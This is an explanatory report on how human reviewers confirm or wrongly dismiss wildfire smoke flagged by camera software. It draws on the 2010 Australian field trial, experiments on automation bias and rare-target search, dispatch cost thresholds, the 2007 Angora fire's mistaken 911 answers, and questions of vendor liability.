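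The results for stationary fires are harder to compare. The observer and both companies were each credited with three, but the observer was off duty for the two night fires and saw them only the next morning. The tower was also empty during one of the daytime windrow fires. Poles on the tower probably hid the blackberry fires and one of the forest fires from Forest Watch's camera.

Each company also reported one of the night fires 10 to 15 minutes before it was lit. Vehicle headlights apparently triggered both reports.

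### Ten correct flags that operators rejected

The table's column for flags comes from a search that FireWatch did after the trial, once the researchers had told the companies where and when the fires were. FireWatch's operators had failed to report 16 burns, including some lit by forestry and parks agencies. The company searched its database for flags that operators had dismissed as false alarms and found that the software had correctly flagged smoke from 10 of the 16 burns.

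FireWatch also proposed matches for four other burns, but three of those flags showed smoke from different fires and one was a false alarm upwind of the burn. It proposed no match for the last two burns.

Five of the ten dismissals were of research fires. FireWatch reported four other research fires, so its software flagged nine of the 12 and its operators accepted four of those nine. In the notation used earlier, *s* was 75% and *r* was 44%, so a third of the fires led to a report.

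Matthews and colleagues thought their data were too limited for detection statistics, and these percentages are very uncertain. With only nine flagged fires, the 95% confidence interval for *r* is 14% to 79%.

Of the nine research fires that burned while the tower observer was on duty, the observer saw seven, FireWatch's software flagged six, and its operators reported one. The software's six included the two blackberry fires that the observer missed. Most of the gap between the cameras and the observer therefore arose during human review. The software may have been slower than the observer, but the published results don't give the times of the flags that operators dismissed.

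FireWatch's analysis warrants caution because the company searched knowing where the fires were, which makes faint smoke much easier to recognize. The company also had an interest in showing that its software had worked. No similar analysis was possible for Forest Watch, so nobody can say whether its software or its operators missed the forest fires.

Four of the ten dismissals were among the closely spaced windrow burns of March 17. The trial's rules required operators to report every fire, but a working fire agency wouldn't want an alert for each pile, and the researchers regarded some of these dismissals as correct operational judgment. Even if all four were correct, operators wrongly dismissed six of the other 12 unreported burns.

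FireWatch's operators did not report any of that day's windrow fires until 3:12 p.m., six hours after the first ignition. Piles from the day before were still burning, so the operators may have mistaken the new smoke for smoke from those piles. That did no harm here, but a wildfire starting next to the piles could have looked the same to them.

The weather was mild, after a wet February and early March. The forest fires spread slowly and produced shallow plumes of mostly white smoke. Earlier Australian experiments suggest that such fires could burn up to seven times as much area in their first hour if the fuel were drier, which would make them easier to see.

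Days of high fire danger are often hazy. From Canberra, the researchers could see 15 to 20 km on an afternoon of extreme fire danger, compared with more than 40 km on a mild one. They expected only a limited improvement in summer.

### How the same operators let no false alarm through

Matthews and colleagues also found that operators identified all of the software's false positives and reported none of them. This does not by itself show that the operators reviewed well, because a reviewer who accepts only flags that clearly show smoke will reject nearly all the fog and dust, along with many fires that are still small and faint.

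A standard model of detection illustrates the trade-off. It assumes that reviewers score each flag on how much it looks like smoke and accept those above a threshold. Real smoke scores higher on average, but the scores for real and false flags overlap.

Suppose FireWatch's operators accepted 44% of real flags and 1% of false ones. The 1% is hypothetical, because the published results don't include the number of false flags they rejected. If the scores for real and false flags follow normal distributions with equal spread, the operators could accept 86% of real flags by accepting weaker evidence, but they would also accept 14% of false ones. With 50 false flags a day, false alarms would rise from one every two days to seven a day. That might be worthwhile in remote forest in midsummer, when a missed fire can do enormous damage, but probably not during burn season.

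The operators' record on false alarms is also slightly weaker than it appears. The two reports that headlights seem to have triggered counted as detections because someone lit a fire there soon afterwards. In Victoria, 5 of Forest Watch's reports and 22 of FireWatch's during the permit season matched neither a permit nor a tower sighting. The researchers couldn't identify any of these as an obvious false alarm, but some of the night images were unclear.

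Strictness may be only part of the explanation. If an image is too poor to distinguish thin smoke from haze, reviewers will make many mistakes however strict they are. Matthews and colleagues thought that more skilled or experienced operators might have done better, but that viewing the landscape through a camera might have been the greater handicap. An agency can make reviewers less strict by changing their instructions, but it needs better cameras to fix poor images.

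### Larger burns and farmers' fires

The systems did better with burns that agencies lit for land management. In Victoria's Otway Ranges, FireWatch reported 12 of 15 burns, though its reports came anywhere from 11 minutes to more than a day after ignition. Forest Watch reported all three burns that took place while it was monitoring its cameras there.

The planned burns were easier tests because crews lit large areas at once, which quickly produced a lot of smoke. The agency also published the locations and scheduled dates, and the researchers didn't stop the companies from looking them up.

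Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Field evaluation of two image-based wildland fire detection systems* that both systems performed well for larger planned fires but poorly for small fires 10 to 20 km away. They also called operator skill an important factor in the performance of every system.

The trial included only one wildfire, at Yeodene in Victoria. FireWatch reported it 43 minutes after someone called the emergency number, by which time crews were already there.

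Farmers lit most of the other fires, and the researchers had no ignition times for them. Near Tumut, the observer and cameras together recorded 47 of these fires while the observer was on duty. The observer reported 45, FireWatch five and Forest Watch two. Most of the fires were well beyond the cameras' intended range of about 15 km, so the cameras' low counts aren't surprising.

In Victoria, the researchers could compare the two camera systems with each other. Between April 6 and May 9, FireWatch reported 114 burns and Forest Watch reported 85, but only 18 burns were reported by both. Those 18 were 16% of FireWatch's burns and 21% of Forest Watch's.

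If the two systems' reports were independent, those percentages would also estimate the share of all burns that each system reported. The true shares could be lower, because both systems find big burns more easily and so tend to find the same ones. They could be higher, because location errors may have kept the researchers from matching some reports. This kind of comparison is cheap because nobody has to light a fire, but it measures the software and its operators together, so the researchers couldn't tell which of them had missed a given burn.

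### Forest Watch in Canada

Forest Watch seems to have done better in an earlier Canadian test. In *Evaluation of three wildfire smoke detection systems*, Schroeder (2003) tested three video systems in Alberta and Saskatchewan in the summer of 2003. Two used software to help an operator find smoke, while the third relied on an operator watching the images.

Schroeder's public summary gives no results. Matthews and colleagues write that Forest Watch reliably detected test fires up to 20 km away but also produced false alarms. They cite two 2004 sources, Schroeder's report and a review of Saskatchewan's detection program by MacAuley, Carr and Johnson.

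These results are roughly the reverse of those near Tumut. A more lenient reviewer could explain the difference, but so could more sensitive software or test fires that made more smoke. It's also unclear whether an operator accepted the false alarms or the software only flagged them.

Later Canadian trials don't settle this. Schroeder (2004), in *Operational trial of the Forest Watch automated wildfire smoke detection system*, tested whether the system could send its data by satellite and use existing communication towers. Ault, Thomasson and Hsieh (2005), in *A second operational trial of the ForestWatch automated smoke-detection system*, describe a three-year trial in Alberta with ten cameras on five towers. It ran until the fall of 2007 and documented the system's performance, reliability and cost. Three fire seasons could have provided much more evidence than the few weeks near Tumut,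 but the Alberta government owns the results, and the public summary doesn't include them.

Ontario's Ministry of Natural Resources (OMNR) tested Forest Watch at two towers in a pilot due to end in October 2010. OMNR's *ForestWatch Automated Tower Wildfire Detection System* states that the system can detect a plume 10 feet by 10 feet within 10 km of a tower. But near Tumut, Forest Watch's operators didn't report a 20-meter windrow fire 8.3 km away. Both accounts could be accurate, since the software might have flagged that fire and an operator might have dismissed it.

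### Current trials in Australia

Victoria is testing commercial smoke detection software again, with A$1.5 million each from the state and federal governments. Forest Fire Management Victoria put cameras on three fire lookouts and a trailer for the 2023–24 season, and proposed adding three more lookouts for 2024–25. The trial is meant to assess the software's reliability and timeliness, including at night and in extreme weather, when lookouts may be unstaffed.

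Victoria is well placed to repeat the 2010 comparison. The agency staffs 64 lookouts with trained observers, and one of the new cameras is at Peters Hill, which was part of the earlier trial. But the agency's account of the project, last updated in October 2024, gives no results and doesn't mention secretly lit fires, who reviews the flags, or whether anyone records the ones they reject.

Western Australia's conservation department sought a contractor for a one-year trial of smoke detection cameras on communication towers in the state's southwest, according to SEN News' *WA Seeks Smoke Detection Camera Trial*. The tender closed on August 22, apparently in 2025, so the trial may have ended only recently or still be under way. According to the article, the trial was meant to assess how effective automated detection is, but there is no mention of a human benchmark, test fires or a record of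 dismissed alerts.

South Australia's trial of Pano AI's system at Mount Crawford includes human review, according to *AI camera to boost bushfire detection at Mount Crawford*, from the state's primary industries department (PIRSA). The camera has not yet operated through a full fire season.

The eight cameras on the state's Limestone Coast detected nearly 90 unplanned fires in three seasons, an average of almost four per camera each season. The department doesn't report how many fires occurred within their view or how many reviewers dismissed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from this figure.

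FWPA modeled fires in the Green Triangle, which includes the Limestone Coast plantations, and estimated average losses of about 600 hectares of plantation a year if detection takes 5 minutes and about 900 if it takes 20. It assumed 25 fires a year, so the extra 15 minutes add an average of 12 hectares to the loss from each fire. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a detection could easily cause a delay that long if nobody else reports the fire.

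### Why the old detection rates no longer apply

Cameras now give reviewers much more detailed and frequent images. In 2010, FireWatch's sensor took grayscale images of 1,360 by 1,024 pixels and needed four to six minutes for a daytime rotation. Forest Watch used standard-definition color cameras that took six minutes per rotation. Pano AI now advertises a rotation every minute, and its cameras are ultra-high definition.

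Matthews and colleagues considered the pattern of movement the critical cue for telling smoke from cloud or dust, and faster rotation lets reviewers see it sooner. After the first view, a reviewer had to wait 8 to 12 minutes for two more at FireWatch's normal rotation, compared with two minutes at a one-minute rotation.

The software has changed at least as much. Forest Watch's program was designed to filter out moving clouds and town lights, while today's developers train their models on large collections of labeled images. FireWatch detected one forest fire in six and Forest Watch detected none, but these results are not sound estimates of what a current system finds.

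Reviewers may have improved too, but better software doesn't guarantee it. If a system flagged 95% of fires and reviewers accepted only 44% of those flags, 42% of the fires would lead to a confirmed alert. More sensitive software also sends reviewers more faint smoke, which is probably the easiest kind to dismiss. Better images could lower the rate of wrongful dismissals and more sensitive software could raise it, and the 2010 result can't show which effect is larger.

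Another trial with secret fires would have to be much larger than the 2010 trial, which had nine flagged fires. If reviewers now accept about 90% of flags of real fires, researchers would need about 140 flagged fires to estimate that rate to within five percentage points.

A search like FireWatch's would be cheaper. Someone could look for rejected flags near the time and place of each wildfire missing from CAL FIRE's count of camera detections. To reduce the effect of hindsight, reviewers who don't know which flags were near wildfires could judge those flags again, mixed with ordinary false ones. This would work only if the agency or vendor keeps rejected flags with their images, times and locations, as FireWatch did in 2010.

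## Experiments on people who check automated detections

In the 2010 Australian trial that Matthews and colleagues reported, operators rejected ten correct flags. A field trial can't show why, but experiments can, because researchers can give people the same images and change one thing at a time, such as how often smoke appears. Few such experiments use smoke images. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cockpits, hospitals, and tasks in which students search for letters on a screen.

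### Three people and 62 camera frames

Dewangan, Pande and colleagues (2021), in *FIgLib & SmokeyNet*, tested three members of their laboratory who had experience checking images for wildfire smoke. The researchers picked one random frame from each of 62 Southern California fires, taken from 40 minutes before to 40 minutes after the fire started, so some frames showed no smoke and others showed a very young plume. Each participant saw the previous frame, usually taken about a minute earlier, then the frame itself, and recorded whether it showed smoke.

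| | Three readers, average | SmokeyNet, the researchers' model |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke frames found (recall) | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| "Smoke" answers that were right (precision) | 93.5% | 89.8% |
| All answers that were right (accuracy) | 78.5% | 83.5% |

The readers seem to have been less prone to false alarms than the model, but their precision isn't comparable with the model's. Their three scores are consistent with each other only if about 43 of the 62 frames, or 70%, showed smoke, compared with about half of the roughly 4,900 images in the model's test. When more of the frames show smoke, a larger share of "smoke" answers is correct, even if the reader is no more skilled.

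Based on the scores, each reader missed about 11 of the 43 smoke frames and wrongly reported smoke in about 2 of the 19 clear ones. If half the frames had contained smoke, the same error rates would have given the readers a precision of about 86%, slightly below the model's. The sample is also too small to establish whether people or the model did better. The 95% confidence interval for the share of smoke frames the readers found runs from about 60% to 85%.

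The readers had less information than the expert who had labeled the images. The expert could use every later frame in the sequence to trace the plume back to the first faint wisp. The readers mostly missed smoke in frames from early in a fire, when another few minutes of footage would have helped.

The participants also didn't see what the software had flagged, and most of their frames contained smoke. Working reviewers see smoke in a much smaller share of what they review. Dewangan and colleagues cite a nine-day field test of an earlier model, on 65 cameras in October 2019, in which only 21% of notifications showed smoke from real fires. The experiment therefore measures how well people see early smoke, which is only part of a reviewer's job.

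How well people and software work together depends on whether they make errors on different images. SmokeyNet repeatedly classified low cloud as smoke, and it missed one fire completely because the smoke rose directly behind a transmission tower. The published results don't show whether the readers made the same mistakes.

Other studies have not filled this gap. In *Measuring and Controlling Cognitive Process of Visual Attention*, Seric, Krstinic and Bogunovic (2019) timed people as they looked for fire in surveillance video and found that the time depended on the scene. They called their results preliminary. Ranadive and colleagues compared their software's speed with a human operator's, but didn't test an operator using the software. *AI4Fire* tested AI models, but no human readers, on images from the same library that Dewangan and colleagues used.

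No published experiment seems to have measured the same people judging smoke both with and without AI help. The design of a sonar study, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, would suit such an experiment. Participants looked for underwater mines in sonar images with an automated aid that raised many false alarms in one block of trials and few in another.

### Following the software

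Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the automated aid is silent, or to follow the aid when it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured both errors. She published the work in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, whom Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) names as her fellow researchers.

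Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

In six of 100 events, the aid failed to give an alert when it should have. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

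Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. This experiment doesn't show that an agency would be better off without detection software.

On average, the students who followed the aid thought its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching made more errors of both kinds. A vendor's analyst and a dispatcher could feel the same way if each regards the other as the real check.

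Dratsch and colleagues showed in 2023 that wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow the system. Mammograms are a better analogy for smoke than cockpit gauges are, because a faint shadow on a scan, like a pale smudge on a ridge, may remain ambiguous however carefully someone looks.

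The results for cases where the software raises no alert apply to any command center where staff used to search the cameras themselves. If they stop searching because the software is usually good, they will catch less of the smoke it misses. This risk was smaller in Sonoma County, where dispatchers mostly weren't watching the cameras anyway.

The finding about wrong instructions applies less to the first person who reviews a flag. Skitka's aid was right 94% of the time, whereas perhaps one in twenty of California's alerts is for a wildfire, by the rough calculation given earlier. Someone who sees nineteen false flags for every fire has little reason to trust the next one. A dispatcher who receives only alerts that a vendor's analysts have confirmed is much more like Skitka's students. If nine in ten of those alerts have been right, the dispatcher may be tempted to send an engine without opening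 the image.

### Overlooking what is rare

The first reviewer is more likely to make the opposite mistake and miss real smoke. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew vision researchers' attention to the prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites their study and two others for the finding that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

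In laboratory search experiments, targets commonly appear in half of the images. They are much rarer in breast cancer screening, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The paper also distinguishes searching images for rare targets from older vigilance experiments, in which people waited for a signal that soon vanished. A flagged frame, like a mammogram, stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, so the newer search experiments are the better guide to smoke review.

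Researchers disagree about the cause, and each explanation has a different implication for smoke:

- **Giving up early.** People who rarely find anything may stop searching sooner. This should matter less in flag review, because the software has already drawn a box around the place to look.
- **Demanding stronger evidence.** *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* describes the theory that, when targets are rare, people detect only the most visible or typical ones. A reviewer affected in this way would accept a tall white column and reject thin haze over a canyon, which may be the newer fire.
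- **Mind wandering.** Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials. As the title indicates, they blame most misses of rare targets on drifting attention. This seems a bigger danger for an analyst who looks at flags all night than for a dispatcher who gets five a day.

For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the explanation that people miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon. This makes it less likely that marking possible smoke with a red box would prevent those misses.

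Further evidence comes from earlier work described by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The prevalence effect disappeared when participants only had to pick the item that looked most like the target. When a later study asked participants to pick an item and then decide whether it was a target, the effect returned in the second decision. Smoke software picks the item and leaves the reviewer to make that second decision, in which people still miss rare targets.

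These experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Their participants usually searched for letters or objects with known shapes for about an hour, and their misses had no serious consequences. Knowing that a missed fire could destroy a town might help reviewers detect smoke. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

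Repeated false alarms could add to the problem by making people distrust the system. Managers in Australia's Green Triangle reported fatigue from too many messages. However, their reports are weaker evidence than an experiment, and most of the messages were correct alerts about planned burns.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The model applied earlier to FireWatch's operators, in which reviewers accept flags above a *threshold* of evidence, comes from signal detection theory. Researchers also use the theory to measure *sensitivity*, or how well a reviewer can tell smoke from everything else. Fatigue and hazy images lower sensitivity, wherever the threshold is.

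If *H* is the share of real smoke a reviewer accepts and *F* is the share of false smoke, the usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who guesses has a *d′* of 0. The readers in Dewangan and colleagues' test accepted 74% of the smoke frames and about 12% of the clear ones, for a *d′* of about 1.8. SmokeyNet's figures, 76% and about 9%, give 2.1. With only 19 clear frames behind the readers' 12%, the difference means very little.

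*Airborne Optical and Thermal Remote Sensing for Wildfire Detection and Monitoring* lists limits on human observers, including eyesight, attention, haze, and the size and distance of the target. Better cameras can help with some of these, but they don't correct a reviewer's habit of rejecting detections after months of false alarms from fog.

A higher threshold for rare events can be reasonable. If a false alarm did as much harm as a missed fire, a reviewer should reject any flag that was more likely false than true. With one fire in twenty flags, that would mean rejecting most doubtful ones. But a missed fire usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

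### When a 1% chance justifies sending an engine

Let *P* be the chance, after someone has looked at the image, that a flag shows a fire needing a response. If nobody goes, the expected cost is *P* times the cost of a missed fire. If an engine goes, it is (1 − *P*) times the cost of a needless dispatch. Sending the engine is cheaper when

*P* > cost of a needless dispatch ÷ (cost of a needless dispatch + cost of a missed fire)

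Suppose a missed fire costs 100 times as much as a needless dispatch. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%.

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence in an image. It is the probability of seeing such an image if there is a fire, divided by the probability of seeing it if there isn't. Multiplying the odds of a fire before the review by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. If 5% of flags are fires, the odds start at 1 to 19. They need to end above 1 to 100, so the ratio has to exceed 19 ÷ 100, or 0.19.

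| Cost of a missed fire, in needless dispatches | Send if the chance of fire exceeds | Likelihood ratio needed, if 5% of flags are fires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.019 |

A ratio below 1 means that the image is evidence against a fire. At 0.19, the image is about five times as likely to come from fog or dust as from a fire, but sending an engine is still just barely worthwhile. A dispatcher who thinks an image probably shows fog should therefore estimate how probable that is before deciding whether to send an engine.

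A single rejection may not be strong enough evidence to keep an engine at the station. A reviewer with the error rates in Dewangan and colleagues' test would reject 26% of real smoke and 88% of false smoke, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.29. It would lower the chance of fire from 5% to 1.5%, which is still above the 1% threshold for dispatch. If 21% of flags were real, as in the 2019 field test, a rejection would lower the chance only to about 7%. These error rates come from frames that the software hadn't selected, so the calculation only illustrates how working reviewers might perform.

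Few agencies would send an engine to every flag with a 1% chance of being a fire, and some have good reasons not to, such as a shortage of crews. A station might have one engine left and a 5% chance that another fire will need it while it is away. With the same costs, sending the engine now adds an expected cost equal to 5 needless dispatches, whether or not the flag is real. This raises the threshold to about 6% and the likelihood ratio needed from 0.19 to about 1.2, which means the image now has to favor a fire at least slightly.

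The harm from wrongly dismissing a detection also depends on how soon someone else would report the fire. Near a town at noon, someone will probably call 911 within minutes, so the agency loses only those minutes. In remote forest at night, the same mistake could delay the response by hours. The harm also depends on the weather and nearby houses, so a single threshold for a whole state would be too low in some places and too high in others.

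Sending a single vehicle to look takes fewer resources than sending a full response, so it makes sense at a lower chance of fire. The same reasoning applies to an analyst at a vendor monitoring center, because passing on a doubtful flag takes a minute or two of the dispatcher's time and doesn't send out an engine. The vendor's threshold should therefore be lower than the agency's, unless the dispatcher is already swamped with alerts.

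### Planting test images

Airports test their screeners during normal work. Software inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and reveals that it was fake once the screener spots it. A smoke detection service could test its reviewers the same way, using images of past fires.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who looked for the letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 test trials that all contained a T, followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary trials without a significant increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, similar test trials raised detection from 68% to 76%.

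The benefit didn't extend to other targets. When every test image contained the same letter, participants got no better at finding the other letter. Planted images of big daytime plumes might therefore not help reviewers recognize thin smoke at dusk, so the set would need to include the faint, distant fires that reviewers are most likely to reject.

The eye-tracking results are a more serious problem for smoke review. Test trials reduced the share of targets that participants never looked at from 17.8% to 12.5%, but did not significantly change how often participants looked straight at a target and failed to identify it. In flag review the software points to the spot, so most wrongful dismissals are presumably of this second kind.

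An agency might also have to plant many test images for them to help. Becker and colleagues concluded that test trials work by making targets seem more common, and their test trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. An agency with 100 flags a day, five of them real fires, would have to plant about 27 images a day to reach 25%.

Planted images are still useful for measurement. At 27 a day, it would take less than a week to collect the 140 or so known fires that a new field trial would need. Estimates for individual reviewers would take longer. The system would have to remove each test image before anyone sent a crew in response.

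### Second readers and hidden scores

Evidence on whether adding a second reader helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. In a second experiment by Skitka, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors with an automated aid as 48 people working alone. The pairs shared a screen, and the second student also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment didn't test two people judging separately.

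Two readers working independently could do better than one, depending on how their answers are combined. If each accepts 74% of real smoke and 12% of false smoke, requiring both to accept a flag keeps only 55% of the real smoke. Requiring only one to accept it keeps 93%, but raises false acceptances to about 23%. The gain would be smaller if both readers have trouble with the same faint plumes.

The second reader needs to see only the flags the first has rejected. Out of 100 flags with five real fires, the first reader would reject about 85. Reviewing those again would recover about one fire and add about ten false alarms. At 90 seconds each, this would take a little over two hours a day for all of California. That seems a small amount of time to find one more fire a day, though the gain depends on the readers being independent.

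To keep the judgments independent, the second reader shouldn't know what the first decided. The system could also hide the software's confidence score until the reviewer has given an answer. Based on the experiments on wrong suggestions, this could plausibly reduce two kinds of error, since a reviewer might accept a false detection because its score is high or reject a real but faint plume because its score is low. The reviewer would still know that the software had flagged something.

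Hiding the score has an advantage over instructions because it doesn't depend on the reviewer's resolve. Skitka found that telling participants they must check the aid didn't reduce their errors, nor did printing "Verify" beside each instruction. Training that explained automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but participants missed as many unannounced events as before. The effect of hiding the score is also easy to test by hiding it for a random half of flags and comparing the answers.

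### Watching a little longer

Reviewers who must answer yes or no have to guess when they are unsure, even if the next few frames might show whether the smoke is real. A third answer, "keep watching", would let them wait for those frames. The dispatch calculation would then need two thresholds for the probability of fire. The agency would send crews above the higher threshold, dismiss the flag below the lower one, and keep watching in between.

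Forcing people to wait before they answer did not eliminate the prevalence effect in the experiments that Becker and colleagues review. Those participants looked at the same picture for longer, but a smoke reviewer who waits gets a new picture, and a plume grows or drifts in ways a dust cloud may not. SmokeyNet took an average of 3.1 minutes to detect a fire, which suggests a few camera rotations are often enough.

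Two independent rejections would also be much stronger evidence than one, lowering the chance of fire in the earlier example from 1.5% to 0.4%, below the 1% threshold. Two judgments by the same person wouldn't be independent, because people tend to stick with a first impression, so a different reviewer could take the second look.

An earlier clear image of the same hillside may also help reviewers. *AI4Fire* found that AI models detected more smoke when they had one, but in the first test the time between the two images revealed whether there was smoke. In a rerun without this clue, the models found an extra 6.3% of the smoke frames. Nobody has repeated this test with people. Wang and colleagues' system already gives its duty staff short video segments, which let them see movement without waiting for another camera rotation.

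A busy reviewer could choose "keep watching" to get rid of a difficult flag, so each flag marked this way needs a time limit and a named person who will look at it again.

### Finding out about rejected flags

In experiments on trust in automation, researchers can immediately tell people whether their judgments were correct. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, 80 participants were given an automated recommendation and judged whether an image was mostly orange or mostly blue. They learned the correct answer after every trial.

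Smoke reviewers get uneven feedback on their mistakes. They are likely to hear about it when they accept a flag and a crew finds only dust, but they may never learn that they rejected a flag of a real fire. The fire may go out by itself, or someone may report it later in a 911 call that nobody connects with the rejected image. After months of hearing mostly about false alarms, a careful reviewer could start requiring stronger evidence before accepting a flag.

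Matching rejected flags with later fire reports would show reviewers what the fires they dismissed looked like, which they otherwise have no way to learn. It would probably improve detection less than supporters might hope. Becker and colleagues found that feedback alone didn't explain the benefit of their test trials, and in an earlier study, bursts of common targets with feedback raised false alarms.

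## Missed and wrongly dismissed fires: investigations, law and contracts

In the best-documented wrongful dismissal of wildfire smoke, dispatchers told the first people who called 911 about the Angora fire on June 24, 2007, that the smoke came from a controlled burn. The fire destroyed 254 homes near South Lake Tahoe, California. No AI was involved, but people reviewing AI camera detections could easily make the same mistake.

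### How dispatchers dismissed the Angora fire

The fire started from an unattended campfire at about 2 p.m., according to *An Assessment of Fuel Treatment Effects on Fire Behavior*, a study for the US Forest Service by Murphy, Rich and Sexton (2007). At 2:02, a man called 911 from a golf course on the south side of the lake and reached a California Highway Patrol center in Truckee, which handled most cell phone calls from the area. The dispatcher told him about a "control burn", and he apologized for the bother. Over the next nine minutes, four more callers got the same answer, according to Firehouse's *9-1-1 Tapes Released in CHP Lake Tahoe Delay*.

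Under highway patrol policy, dispatchers were not to make this judgment themselves. They were supposed to keep callers on the line and transfer them to a local fire department, but they let the callers hang up, the Nevada Appeal reported. The fire department could have checked whether there was a burn.

Nobody has explained publicly why the dispatchers believed there was a controlled burn. Captain Gary Ross, who commanded the Truckee office, knew of nothing that would have given them that idea. Leona Allen, a dispatcher in South Lake Tahoe, told Reed she remembered someone in Truckee calling to ask about a controlled burn, and that she had answered there was none. Reed's article, *S. Tahoe dispatch sends units within seconds to Angora*, doesn't give the time of the call, which may have come too late to correct the mistake.

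Officials disagreed about whether the dismissals delayed the response. The Nevada Appeal estimated a delay of seven to nine minutes, based on the 911 recordings. Ross first said the dismissals had delayed the response, but he later called that a preliminary assessment. A Forest Service spokesman told the newspaper there was no delay, because firefighters had seen the smoke themselves and set out without waiting for a dispatcher. Allen's center received its first call at 2:09:13 and alerted crews within 13 seconds. If the two centers' clocks matched, that was a little over seven minutes after the first call to Truckee. Nobody has published when the first firefighters left on their own.

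It's also unclear whether seven minutes would have saved any homes. Humidity fell to 8%, a record low for the date, and witnesses estimated gusts of up to 40 mph. Murphy and colleagues write that the fire quickly spread into the treetops. Crews have the best chance of containing a fire while it is small, but under those conditions they might have failed to contain this one even with the extra time.

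The official review by the California-Nevada Tahoe Basin Fire Commission (2008), which the two states' governors set up after the fire, doesn't settle these questions. The commission spent only "a little time" on the fire itself, and its findings on fire suppression don't discuss the mistaken 911 answers. They describe a confusing system in which as many as seven dispatch centers could send crews to the area, and some had taken up to several hours to notify the center responsible for coordinating them.

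The highway patrol investigated its dispatchers. Five years later, it refused to release the report, saying it was a personnel record.

After the fire, the Truckee center started a log of planned burns. On days without a burn, dispatchers transfer anyone who reports a wildfire. On burn days, they first ask whether the fire looks out of control, which is hard for a caller miles away to judge. Allen's center in South Lake Tahoe already had a simpler rule of sending crews if there was any doubt. An equivalent rule for camera review would let reviewers lower a flag's priority because of a planned burn, but never reject it for that reason without calling the burn crew.

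### No documented camera case

No investigation, lawsuit or news report from 2023 to 2026 seems to describe a wildfire that grew because a reviewer missed, dismissed or failed to act on a particular camera flag. A case could still exist in an agency's files or a local court. Operators in the 2010 Australian trial dismissed correct flags, so the lack of public cases is poor evidence that reviewers don't do the same in routine use.

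A dismissed smoke report usually comes to light because the person who telephoned knows about it. In September 2012, a couple in the Oregon woods reported smoke to a dispatch center, where the dispatcher took no notes and sent nobody, according to IRE (2012), an organization of investigative journalists. The Pole Creek Fire went on to burn more than 40 square miles. A camera flag has no outside caller, so when a reviewer rejects one, nobody outside the room knows it existed.

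Investigators may not check whether a camera detected a fire. *The Mono County Pack Fire Emergency Communication Issues*, a Mono County Grand Jury report, examined the response to a California fire that destroyed 30 structures in November 2025. The jurors used radio recordings, call logs, agency reports and six interviews. Their list of documents includes no camera images or detection logs, although they noted that the dispatchers were 50 miles away and couldn't see the fire. If a camera had flagged the smoke, those documents might not have shown it.

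Lawsuits concentrate on whoever started the fire. *How wildfire litigation became big business in America* (Dickie, 2026) describes suits against utilities as a fallback for covering rising losses, with payouts in the billions. Utilities are an especially attractive target in California because, under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, a utility whose equipment starts a fire can owe property owners compensation even if it wasn't careless. A lawyer with that claim has little reason to spend money proving that an analyst also misread an image.

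This could change. Western states, including California, are considering protections for utilities, according to *Wildfire Lawsuits Against Utilities Fuel a Debate Over Who Should Pay* (Dickie, 2026). If homeowners can recover less from utilities, their lawyers may consider suing detection companies.

Public databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap, because they depend largely on news coverage, and companies and agencies publicize their successes. For example, OECD's *AI Systems Enable Early Wildfire Detection and Response in Western US* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, records the quick containment of the Diamond Fire in Arizona.

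### If the software never flags the smoke

Suppose a fire starts in a California forest and burns 20 homes. A utility pays for the nearest camera, a vendor's software and analysts check the images, and a state command center receives the alerts they confirm. A public university runs a second camera network nearby. Who is responsible depends on where the detection failed.

If the software never flagged the smoke, the vendor's main obligation is to its customer, the utility. One missed fire doesn't necessarily break the contract, particularly if the vendor never promised a detection rate. Software suppliers also commonly disclaim any warranty that their product will be error-free, and cap their liability at roughly a year's fees. News reports on smoke detection contracts rarely include these terms, so it's hard to tell how many agencies have accepted them.

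Austin's contract with Pano AI allows for about $645,000 a year. If each of the 20 homes were worth a hypothetical $600,000, a cap equal to a year of those fees would cover about 5% of the loss.

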